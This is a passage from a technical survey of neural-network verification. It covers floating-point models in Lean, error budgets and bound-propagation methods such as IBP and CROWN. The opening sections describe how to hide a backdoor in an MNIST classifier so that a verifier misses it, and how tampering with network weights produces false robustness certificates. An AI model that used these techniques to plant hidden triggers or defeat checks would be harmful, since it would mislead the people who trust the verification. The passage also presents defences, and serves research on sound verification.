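They then used the simple version of the switch to add a backdoor to an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise have predicted. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so brightening it by just over 0.05 triggers the backdoor, and MIPVerify was checking changes of up to 0.1. An attacker could therefore cause an error on 100% of the test images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

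Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to change each weight at random by about one part in a billion. This leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged but stops ω and −ω from cancelling exactly. It disabled the switch about half the time, and when it didn't, MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images.

A Lean proof over the reals would have stopped this attack without any defence, because in exact arithmetic the switch works and the property is false. Such a proof doesn't help when the property is true over the reals but the deployed program violates it. George and colleagues cite an argument by Szász and colleagues (2025) that soundness for a real-valued model doesn't automatically carry over to the deployed floating-point network. Suppose a unit computes 2^25 − 2^25 + 1 in binary32. It outputs 1 on a machine that adds from left to right and 0 on one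 that adds the last two terms first. If the network violates the property only when this unit outputs 0, every correct proof about the real-valued network will miss the violation, however precise the verifier's own arithmetic is.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a formally verified certifier that Tobler and colleagues built to compute in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. Murray found false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of the test images found none at the perturbation sizes people normally certify.

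Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in its last hidden layer and setting the output layer's biases to subtract the effect. Over the reals this changes almost nothing, so the certificates stay essentially the same. In binary32 the large values cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. After the same tampering, he found 204 false certificates for a network trained on pictures of clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

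Rounding is therefore a minor worry for someone verifying a network they trained themselves with ordinary weights, but a serious one for someone checking a network from an untrusted source.

### Floating-point numbers in Lean

Arithmetic on Lean's native types `Float` and `Float32` runs at hardware speed. According to George and colleagues, these types are opaque to the kernel, which can't compute with their values because they aren't encoded in Lean's logic. Even the commutativity of native addition can't be proved. A user can evaluate one particular sum with `native_decide`, which records the answer as an axiom, but this doesn't help prove a claim about every input in a region.

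TorchLean defines its own floating-point numbers inside Lean. The first definition, `IEEE32Exec`, is a bit-level model of binary32. A number is a pattern of 32 bits, and addition is an ordinary Lean function that takes two patterns and returns a third. The model includes the standard's separate positive and negative zeros, the extremely small numbers called subnormals, infinities, and the "not a number" value that results from operations such as 0/0. Lean can both run the addition function and prove theorems about it.

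Proofs about bit patterns are laborious, so TorchLean also has a model called FP32, which performs each operation on real numbers and then rounds the result to the nearest binary32 value. For 2^24 + 1, it computes 16,777,217 and rounds this to 16,777,216. An error bound takes one line in FP32, because rounding changes a number by at most one part in 2^24 outside the subnormal range. The bounds for separate operations combine into a bound for the network.

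A theorem connects the two models. For each core operation, it has the form

toReal(op(x, y)) = fp32Round(toReal(x) op toReal(y))

where toReal converts a bit pattern to the real number it represents. George and colleagues extend this from single operations to whole expressions, so a user can prove an error bound in the easier model and apply it to the bit-level one.

The theorem covers only executions in which every value stays finite. The largest finite number in binary32 is about 3.4 × 10^38, and doubling it gives infinity, which is not a real number. A complete argument must therefore also rule out overflow. Murray does this one layer at a time, by showing that the largest value each layer could produce, including rounding, is below the limit. Ordinary networks in binary32 pass this check by a wide margin.

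Both models are definitions in Lean, so the theorem connecting them doesn't show that a particular processor behaves like either one. That remains an assumption, but a fairly safe one for basic arithmetic on a processor that follows IEEE 754.

Functions such as exp are harder than addition, because IEEE 754 specifies every bit of a sum, but two maths libraries can return slightly different values for exp(1). TorchLean can call Arb/FLINT, an outside library that returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true value, such as [2.71828, 2.71829] for exp(1). Lean's kernel doesn't check that guarantee, and George and colleagues list the library as a trust boundary.

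A verifier that computes bounds in floating point must also allow for its own rounding, usually by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For (2^24 + 1) − 2^24, the addition gives the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2] and the subtraction gives [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1. TorchLean includes this kind of interval arithmetic on top of `IEEE32Exec`, with proofs that the intervals contain the exact results. But the program that George and colleagues ran on competition-style benchmarks computes its bounds with the faster native `Float`, so a "safe" result from it is an executable check whose arithmetic the kernel can't examine.

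More recent versions of TorchLean get their number formats from a separate package, FloatLib. It supports binary32, the much more precise binary128, and custom binary formats, and a user can train a small model entirely in its arithmetic. FloatLib also has a tactic, `roundoff`, which reads an operator's Lean code and proves a bound on its rounding error for every IEEE format. Before this, someone would have had to derive each operator's bound by hand. TorchLean runs the tactic on every operator in its library, and an automated check fails if anyone adds a public operator without registering it or makes an existing analysis worse.

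The library now includes rounding bounds for two larger computations, the running softmax in FlashAttention (a fast method of computing attention in transformers) and a whole transformer block. The theorem for the block requires the user to supply bounds on the weights and on the exact value at each stage. By contrast, TorchLean's proofs that its gradients are correct concern real arithmetic and don't bound rounding error.

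### Closing the gap with an error budget

Proving a property directly about bit patterns is rarely practical. It is easier to prove the property over the reals with a margin, prove separately that rounding changes the output by less than that margin, and combine the two results.

Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of dot products, Σ wᵢxᵢ. Write u for the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in binary32. In a sum of n products, each product is rounded once when it is computed and then passes through at most n − 1 additions. Rounding can therefore scale it by at most n factors, each between 1 − u and 1 + u. Murray uses the resulting standard bound:

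|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ · Σ |wᵢ||xᵢ|, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≤ nu / (1 − nu)

(A further term covers products in the subnormal range. For 1,024 products in binary32 it is below 10⁻⁴², so it rarely matters.)

For n = 1024, nu is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁴, and γₙ is about 0.000061. Suppose that the absolute values of the products add up to 20. The rounding error is then at most 20 × 0.000061, or about 0.0012. If a theorem over the reals shows that the output is at most 0.95, and the safety limit is 1, the verified margin of 0.05 is about forty times the possible error. Combining the two facts in Lean is simple:

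```lean
example (y yhat : ℝ) (h1 : y ≤ 19 / 20)
    (h2 : |yhat - y| ≤ 1 / 800) : yhat ≤ 1 := by
  have h3 := (abs_le.mp h2).2
  linarith
```

Here `y` is the exact output, `yhat` is the computed one, and 1/800 is slightly more than the error bound.

The bound depends on the sum of the absolute values, which can be large even when the dot product itself is small. If the absolute values added up to 1,000, the error bound would be 0.061, which exceeds the margin of 0.05. An error budget detects Murray's tampered networks for the same reason. In the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the absolute values add up to about 2^25, so the bound is about 6, which is too large for anyone relying on it to trust the answer. The actual error is 1.

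Each layer of a network passes its error to the next. The next layer can magnify that error by at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and it adds rounding error of its own. If each layer at most doubles the incoming error and adds at most 0.001, the error is at most 0.001 after one layer, 0.003 after two and 0.007 after three. ReLU doesn't increase this bound, because it involves no rounding and never moves two values further apart. In a deep network, the bound can be far larger than the actual error.

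Murray built a robustness certifier on this principle. The real-arithmetic version takes the gap between the winning score and each rival score, then subtracts the most that a permitted perturbation could shrink it. If every result is positive, the label can't change. The floating-point version also subtracts two terms for rounding error, one for computing the gap on the original input and one for running the network on whichever perturbed input it later receives.

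The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the attacks. The price is that it also rejects some inputs that the real-arithmetic version certifies:

| Dataset | Certified over the reals | Certified in binary32 | Certified in binary32 with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

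The extra measurements compare the network's 32-bit values with those from the same network run in 64-bit arithmetic, and the measured difference replaces part of the worst-case estimate. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the inputs. Rounding error grows with the size of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the tiny perturbations being certified. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have the same architecture.

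Lower precision can make the method useless. Murray's certifier certified nothing in binary16, which has u = 2⁻¹¹. For n = 1024, the factor γₙ is then about 0.65, so the possible error is about 65% of the sum of absolute values.

He proved the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. A Lean version could use the same mathematics, and FloatLib's `roundoff` tactic would probably handle much of the operator-level work.

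### Summation order, fused operations and GPU kernels

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In binary32, (2^24 + 1) + 1 is 2^24, because each 1 is lost to rounding, but 2^24 + (1 + 1) is 2^24 + 2. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, sums the parts in parallel and combines the results. George and colleagues note that some GPU operations can use a different order on each run, so the same program may give slightly different results for the same input.

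A bit-level theorem about one summation order therefore doesn't cover another. The dot-product bound covers every order, because each product goes through at most n − 1 additions. This is a strong reason to prefer an error budget to an exact simulation, even when the simulation is feasible.

Many processors also have a fused multiply-add, which computes a·b + c and rounds once instead of twice. If a = b = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), separate operations round the product to 1 + 2⁻¹¹ and return 0, while the fused operation returns the exact answer, 2⁻²⁴. Fusing removes a rounding, so the dot-product bound still holds, but a bit-level model with separate operations would give the wrong bits.

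The bound doesn't apply to some optimisations. Winograd convolution doesn't compute each output as a plain dot product, and hardware that uses a less precise format has a larger u. Jia and Rinard warn that changes like these either invalidate a sound verifier's guarantee or require a new analysis, and recommend that such verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

George and colleagues handle GPU code with written contracts that require each GPU program to approximately match the Lean definition of its operation, under stated conditions on shapes, number format, rounding mode and summation order. If they have only tested the match, they record it as an assumption. TorchLean's current GPU code calls LibTorch, PyTorch's underlying C++ library, which the Lean proofs do not cover.

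### The cost of bit-level arithmetic

George and colleagues ran an experiment that illustrates how slow the bit-level model is. They were building a neural controller together with a function meant to show that the controller keeps a system stable. The first stage trains both networks, and the second searches for points where the stability conditions fail, so that further training can remove these failures. Starting from the same first-stage weights, they ran one small round of the second stage in two ways, each with networks of width 100, ten candidate points and a single search step.

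PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean, using `IEEE32Exec`, took about 1,212 seconds (20 minutes), roughly 80,000 times as long. A full training run, with thousands of such steps, would be infeasible.

The results also differed. PyTorch ended with a positive loss at 9 of the 10 candidates and TorchLean at 7, although both runs used 32-bit arithmetic. George and colleagues don't explain the difference. Rounding differences of around one part in ten million seem unlikely to change the sign of the loss at two candidates after one step, unless those losses were very close to zero. A difference in how the programs choose or update the candidates is at least as plausible. Either way, the two runs can't be treated as the same computation at different speeds, and the experiment doesn't show that the bit-level model reproduces what PyTorch computes.

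## Over-approximating a network with intervals and linear bounds

The error budget in the previous section starts from a bound that must first be found and proved over the real numbers. The hand proof for the two-ReLU network had four cases, one for each way the ReLUs can be on or off. A network with 100 *unstable* ReLUs, whose pre-activations can be negative or positive on the input region, has up to 2^100 cases.

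Incomplete verifiers avoid splitting into cases by computing an *over-approximation*, a simple set that contains every output the network can produce, and checking the property on that set. The simplest sets are boxes, and linear inequalities give tighter sets. George and colleagues implement both in TorchLean.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose that each input h_j of a linear layer lies between l_j and u_j, and that the layer computes z_i = b_i + Σ_j W_ij h_j. A term with a positive weight is largest when h_j = u_j, and a term with a negative weight is largest when h_j = l_j. Write W⁺ for the weight matrix with its negative entries replaced by zero, and W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries replaced by zero. Then

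upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so an input between l and u gives an output between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). The same argument works for any increasing function, such as tanh.

In the small network, z2 = x1 − x2 has one positive and one negative weight. Its upper bound is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2 and its lower bound is −2. The bounds for z1 are the same, so each ReLU output lies in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. This interval for y is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

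Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use an equivalent form that needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. They store the midpoint and half-width of each interval, pass the midpoint through the layer as usual, and multiply the half-width by the absolute values of the weights. IBP therefore takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

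Each interval is as tight as possible given the intervals before it, but the bounds are loose because the method treats the values in a layer as independent. For y to reach 4, z1 and z2 would both have to be 2, which requires x2 to be both 1 and −1. The bounds are loose even without ReLUs, since z1 + z2 equals 2·x1 and lies in [−2, 2], but adding the intervals for z1 and z2 gives [−4, 4].

Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this loss by merging the last layer with the property. Suppose a network's two class scores are h + 1 and h, where h lies between 0 and 10. The first score is always higher, but the separate intervals, [1, 11] and [0, 10], allow the second to be higher by as much as 9. Subtracting the formulas before computing any interval shows that the first is higher by exactly 1.

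### The triangle relaxation

Linear bounds keep track of how values depend on one another. A linear layer needs no approximation, so the only choice is which straight lines to use as bounds for each ReLU.

Let h = ReLU(z), where l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. Both formulas are exact. In the remaining case, l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable.

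The graph of an unstable ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). It bends upwards, so it stays below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower bounds are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the *triangle relaxation* its name. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so halving both l and u divides it by four.

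Fast methods use a single lower line instead of two. The bound h ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

In the small network, both ReLUs are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper lines are h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1.

### Backward substitution

CROWN uses these lines to bound the whole network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced it, and a method called DeepPoly does essentially the same thing. To get an upper bound on the output, CROWN works backwards:

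1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.
2. Replace each value h by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each z by the linear formula that defines it, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then maximise the resulting linear function over the input region.

The last step is easy for a box. If each input can differ from a central point x̂ by at most ε, the maximum of a·x + c is a·x̂ + c + ε·Σ|a_i|. A lower bound works the same way, with the upper and lower lines swapped.

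For the small network, the steps give

y = h1 + h2 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel because the substitution comes before the maximum. Computing the interval for each line first would give [0, 2] for each, and the upper bounds would again add up to 4.

CROWN needs l and u for every unstable ReLU before it can draw the lines. It finds them by treating each pre-activation as an output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. Every layer therefore needs its own backward pass, and the number of layer-by-layer steps grows roughly with the square of the depth. Implementations skip the passes that can't tighten the bounds. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ program that runs IBP first and then uses backward substitution only where it could improve the result. It can't improve the bounds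 on the first layer's pre-activations when the input region is a box, for example, because IBP is already exact there.

In 2018, CROWN could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. It certified perturbations up to 26% larger than those of its predecessor, Fast-Lin, which required the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. In the small network, Fast-Lin's lower lines would be h1 ≥ z1/2 and h2 ≥ z2/2. These give y ≥ x1, so y ≥ −1, although y is never negative.

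### Choosing the lower slopes

CROWN chooses α separately for each ReLU. A common rule is to minimise the area between the two lines, which means α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 if it is smaller. In the small network the areas are equal, so the rule doesn't favour either value, but the resulting bounds differ. With α = 0 for both ReLUs, the bound is y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. With α = 1 for both, y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so the bound is −2.

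The method known as α-CROWN searches for the best slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced it as a replacement for slower linear-programming solvers. For fixed slopes, backward substitution gives a lower line L(x, α) and an upper line U(x, α) for the output, where α now stands for the slopes of all the ReLUs. The best bounds are

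lower bound = max over α of [min over x of L(x, α)]

upper bound = min over α of [max over x of U(x, α)]

The program improves α by gradient steps, as in ordinary training, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. If the search doesn't reach the best α, the bound is looser but still valid, because every α in the range gives a valid bound. LeCates and Wu note that their program, like the other leading tools, computes in floating point, so its soundness still depends on rounding.

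It may seem odd that α affects the upper bound, since it appears only in the lower lines. LeCates and Wu explain that a negative weight brings the lower line into the upper bound. Suppose that the small network subtracted its second ReLU, so that its output was h1 − h2. The upper bound would use h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and −h2 ≤ −αz2, which give

h1 − h2 ≤ (1/2 − α)·x1 + (1/2 + α)·x2 + 1.

With α = 1, the maximum over the square is 3. With any α from 0 to 1/2 it is 2, which is exact because the output is 2 at (1, 1). But in the original network both output weights are positive, so α doesn't appear in the upper bound and no choice of slopes can improve on 3.

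α-CROWN remains current. According to LeCates and Wu, it underlies the top two tools in each of the last two VNN-COMP competitions. On the 2025 benchmarks that their own program supports, it produced comparable or tighter bounds than the standard Python implementation, and took less time overall.

### The same bounds as a linear program

A *linear program* is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula subject to linear constraints. The triangle relaxation turns the bounding problem into one. In the example, the variables are x1, x2, z1, z2, h1 and h2. The constraints are the limits on the inputs, the two equations for z1 and z2, and three inequalities for each ReLU. Maximising h1 + h2 gives 3.

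The bound has a short proof, made by multiplying some of the constraints by constants and adding them up:

```
 1  × ( h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 )
 1  × ( h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 )
1/2 × ( z1 = x1 + x2 )
1/2 × ( z2 = x1 − x2 )
 1  × ( x1 ≤ 1 )
-----------------------
       h1 + h2 ≤ 3
```

Multipliers on inequalities must be non-negative, because a negative one would reverse the inequality. Any permitted multipliers that leave h1 + h2 on the left and a constant on the right prove a valid upper bound. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is a second linear program, called the *dual*. For linear programs like this one, the best dual bound equals the optimum of the original program.

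The slope α is a multiplier: adding α times the inequality h ≥ z to (1 − α) times the inequality h ≥ 0 gives h ≥ αz. CROWN therefore constructs a solution of the linear program's dual without a linear-programming solver, and α-CROWN improves that solution. Xu and colleagues explain that the best α gives the same answer as the linear program if both use the same limits l and u for every ReLU.

α-CROWN can even beat a linear program whose limits are fixed in advance. Changing the slopes in early layers also tightens l and u in later layers, so the later triangles shrink during the search. It can't beat a linear program that has the tightest l and u obtainable from triangles at every neuron, but computing all of those is very expensive.

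### Why the bound stops at 3

In the small network, l and u are exact because z1 and z2 each reach −2 and 2 at corners of the square. All the looseness comes from the triangles, and no tighter convex shape can replace them.

For the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1 and both ReLU outputs are 1. The point (z, h) = (1, 1.5) lies on the line segment between (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which are both on the ReLU's graph. A convex set that contains two points also contains the segment between them, so every convex relaxation of the graph contains (1, 1.5). If the verifier relaxes the two ReLUs separately, it must therefore allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, which gives y = 3. So no method that relates each ReLU's output only to its own pre-activation, through a convex set, can prove y ≤ 2.5.

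### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that verifiers that relax one layer's nonlinear function at a time, including IBP, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN, can't do better than the best relaxation of that kind. For a ReLU network, this is the linear program that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle. Working with the dual doesn't tighten the bound, even if it is the dual of the original problem with its exact ReLUs.

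They then measured how much this matters. For each image, they solved linear programs layer by layer to find upper and lower bounds for the neurons, then used those bounds in a final set of programs that compared the correct class with each of the others. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

The table below gives each network's *robust error*, the share of MNIST test images that it misclassifies either unchanged or after some permitted change. Attacks give a lower bound on this error because every successful attack is a real failure, while verifiers give an upper bound because every proof rules out failure on one image. Each network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel.

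| Training | ε | Found by attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best triangle bounds | Fast triangle bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To tighten the fast bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary network, the exact solver gives an upper bound of 13.48% on the robust error, while the best triangle bounds give only 26.41%. So on at least 12.9% of the test images, the network is robust but no method in the family can prove it. The years of computation improved on the fast bounds, but most of the gap remained.

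Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest perturbation that leaves the label unchanged, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified size was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These ratios are weaker evidence than the table because the attack may have missed a smaller perturbation that changes the label, which would inflate them.

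### How looseness grows with depth

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness in the bounds: ignoring how values in the same layer depend on one another, relaxing every unstable ReLU, and computing each layer's bounds from earlier bounds that are already loose, so that looseness accumulates with depth.

Interval bounds can loosen very quickly as layers are added. For example, a network might stack copies of the layer that maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), with no ReLUs between them. Two copies map (x1, x2) to (2·x1, 2·x2), so the true range of each value doubles every two layers, but the range IBP computes doubles at every layer. For inputs in [−1, 1], the true range after ten layers is [−32, 32], while IBP gives [−1024, 1024]. Backward substitution would be exact here because it loses nothing at linear layers.

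With ReLUs, linear bounds also get worse as the network gets deeper. Suppose a later layer contains the unit ReLU(y − 2.5), where y is the output of the small network. Since y never exceeds 2, the unit is always off. But CROWN bounds y between 0 and 3, so the unit's pre-activation appears to lie between −2.5 and 0.5. The verifier has to treat the unit as unstable and use a triangle whose upper line reaches 0.5. If the next weight is 10, the final bound is off by 5. With the correct upper limit of 2, the unit would be stable and add no error.

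A better bound in an early layer can therefore be worth much more than the same improvement at the output.

### Constraints that involve several neurons

The bound of 3 came from relaxing the two ReLUs separately, and a constraint that links them removes the problem. For any number z, ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. Adding this up for both ReLUs gives

h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

On the input square, |z1| + |z2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 2. Hence

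h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2,

which is exactly the true maximum and proves y ≤ 2.5.

The constraint would be false if z1 and z2 could vary independently between −2 and 2, because at z1 = z2 = 2 the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. A verifier must therefore determine which pairs (z1, z2) are possible before it can derive the constraint, which is part of why such methods require so much computation. A layer with hundreds of neurons also has a great many groups of neurons to choose from.

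*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids joint constraints by relating each ReLU's output to the neuron's individual inputs as well as to their weighted sum. In the example, h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1. Similarly, h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2 again. The paper's fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method that uses only triangles.

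*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes joint constraints for groups of neurons by approximating the convex hull of each group's possible values, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier work for ReLU networks, up to 30% more for sigmoid and up to 34% more for tanh.

A constraint such as h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 is also an example of a *cutting plane*. The term comes from mixed-integer programming, which represents an unstable ReLU exactly by adding a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

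h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

The constraints force h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0. Allowing s to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes some of these fractional solutions without removing any solution where s is 0 or 1.

General-purpose solvers are good at finding cutting planes, but the early versions of CROWN couldn't use them. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended backward substitution to accept any cutting plane, including those that link neurons in different layers. Each cutting plane has its own multiplier β, which the program optimises along with α. In the small network, the triangles give y ≤ x1 + 2 and the cutting plane gives y ≤ x1 + 1. Adding (1 − β) times the first to β times the second gives y ≤ x1 + 2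 − β, so the upper bound on y falls from 3 to 2 as β rises from 0 to 1.

GCP-CROWN runs an ordinary solver on the CPU to generate cutting planes while the GPU splits cases and computes bounds. It was the first verifier to solve every problem in the standard oval20 benchmark, averaging less than five seconds per problem. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

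More recent work tries to get the benefit without paying for a general-purpose solver or for joint constraints on every neuron:

- *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives cutting planes from cases the verifier has already settled. Suppose it has shown that there is no counterexample with ReLUs 1 and 2 on and ReLU 3 off. The inequality s1 + s2 − s3 ≤ 1 then rules out that combination everywhere else in the search. The method solved benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.
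- *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a heuristic to select a few neurons, computes joint constraints for those, and relaxes the rest separately.

Joint constraints can't remove all the looseness. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first part of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint, (1, 1). The second part takes these outputs, u1 and u2, and computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. A convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time must include the midpoint, where the formula gives 0, however many neurons it considers together. Larger weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

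Considering several layers at once doesn't solve the problem either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Mao and colleagues prove that even a relaxation spanning 99% of the layers fails on some network. They insert layers that pass their input through unchanged, until the two important parts are too far apart for the relaxation to connect them. All their proofs have been formalised in Lean, but they concern relaxations in general and don't verify any trained network.

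They also found that with triangles alone, no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers gets exact bounds. For example, max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a maximum of 1 when both inputs lie in [0, 1], but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. But with joint constraints, every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces has some network with exact bounds. The general construction isn't a practical verifier, since building the network requires already knowing the exact bounds.

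They conclude that a complete verifier can't rely on convex relaxation alone and should combine it with splitting the problem into cases.

### Smooth activation functions

CROWN also works for functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which have no straight pieces. It needs one line above the curve and one below it between l and u.

Both functions bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. If the whole interval is on the left, the line joining the endpoints lies above the curve, and any tangent lies below it. If the whole interval is on the right, the joining line lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. When the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the curve's left endpoint and is tangent to the curve at a point d to the right of zero. For tanh on [−2, 2], d is about 0.77 and the line has a slope of about 0.58. If d is greater than u, CROWN uses the line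 joining the endpoints instead.

A program has to find d numerically, and a small error can make the line cross the curve. One remedy is to use the tangent at a slightly larger d. That tangent stays above the curve on the whole interval and is only a little looser.

Splitting cases helps less with smooth functions than with ReLU. Each half of a ReLU is a straight line, so one split removes the approximation, but half of a tanh curve is still curved and has to be approximated. Transformers also need bounds for softmax and for products of two variables, which take different techniques.

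### Training networks that are easier to bound

One can train a network for which simple bounds are tight, instead of improving the bounds for a given network. Gowal and colleagues did this with IBP. At each training step, they compute worst-case scores by taking the IBP lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the loss on these worst-case scores. Training starts with ε = 0 and only the ordinary loss, then gradually increases both ε and the weight on the worst-case loss. Training worked less well without the gradual increase in ε.

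Interval bounds on the resulting networks were much tighter than one would expect from such a crude method. The table compares the robust error that IBP alone could guarantee with the figure from a much slower exact solver, run for up to ten minutes per image.

| Dataset | ε | IBP alone | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
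| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

Training was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for an earlier method based on linear programming. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the guaranteed error fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%.

A different approach, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to Xiao and others, penalises unstable ReLUs during training. A stable ReLU needs no triangle relaxation or case split, so the trained network is easier for an exact solver to verify.

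Training a network to be verifiably robust makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. On a version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 images, Gowal and colleagues' network misclassified 84.04% of unmodified test images, against 48.84% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its error under perturbations of up to ε = 1/255 was guaranteed to be at most 93.87%. The classifier was too inaccurate to deploy, but this bound was still better than guessing among the 1,000 classes, and in 2018 no one else had proved any robustness on ImageNet for perturbations of this kind.

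Mao and colleagues suggest that training with joint constraints might give better results, because the networks could then represent more functions with exact bounds. They leave practical algorithms to future work. Such training wouldn't help someone who has to verify a deployed network that they can't retrain.

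## Proving and checking bounds in Lean

The arguments for the bounds in the previous section were made on paper, and a program that computes them can still have a bug, such as using a lower limit where an upper one belongs. Lean can guard against such bugs in two ways, and TorchLean has some of both. One can prove the bounding program correct for every network it accepts, or let an unproved program compute the bounds and use Lean to check its output each time.

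### Interval bounds, one operation at a time

Interval bound propagation is sound if, for every input in the region, every value in the network lies in its computed interval. The proof needs one lemma for each kind of operation. For ReLU, the lemma is short:

```lean
theorem relu_interval {l u z : ℝ} (hl : l ≤ z) (hu : z ≤ u) :
    max l 0 ≤ max z 0 ∧ max z 0 ≤ max u 0 :=
  ⟨max_le_max hl le_rfl, max_le_max hu le_rfl⟩
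```

This is the ReLU rule from the previous section, and the Mathlib theorem `max_le_max` proves both inequalities. The lemma for a linear layer takes more work because multiplying an inequality by a negative weight reverses it, but the proof uses only that fact and the addition of inequalities.

An induction along the graph then joins the lemmas together. For the two-ReLU network, IBP produces this table:

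| id | Operation | Interval for each entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | input | [−1, 1], [−1, 1] |
| 1 | linear | [−2, 2], [−2, 2] |
| 2 | relu | [0, 2], [0, 2] |
| 3 | linear | [0, 4] |

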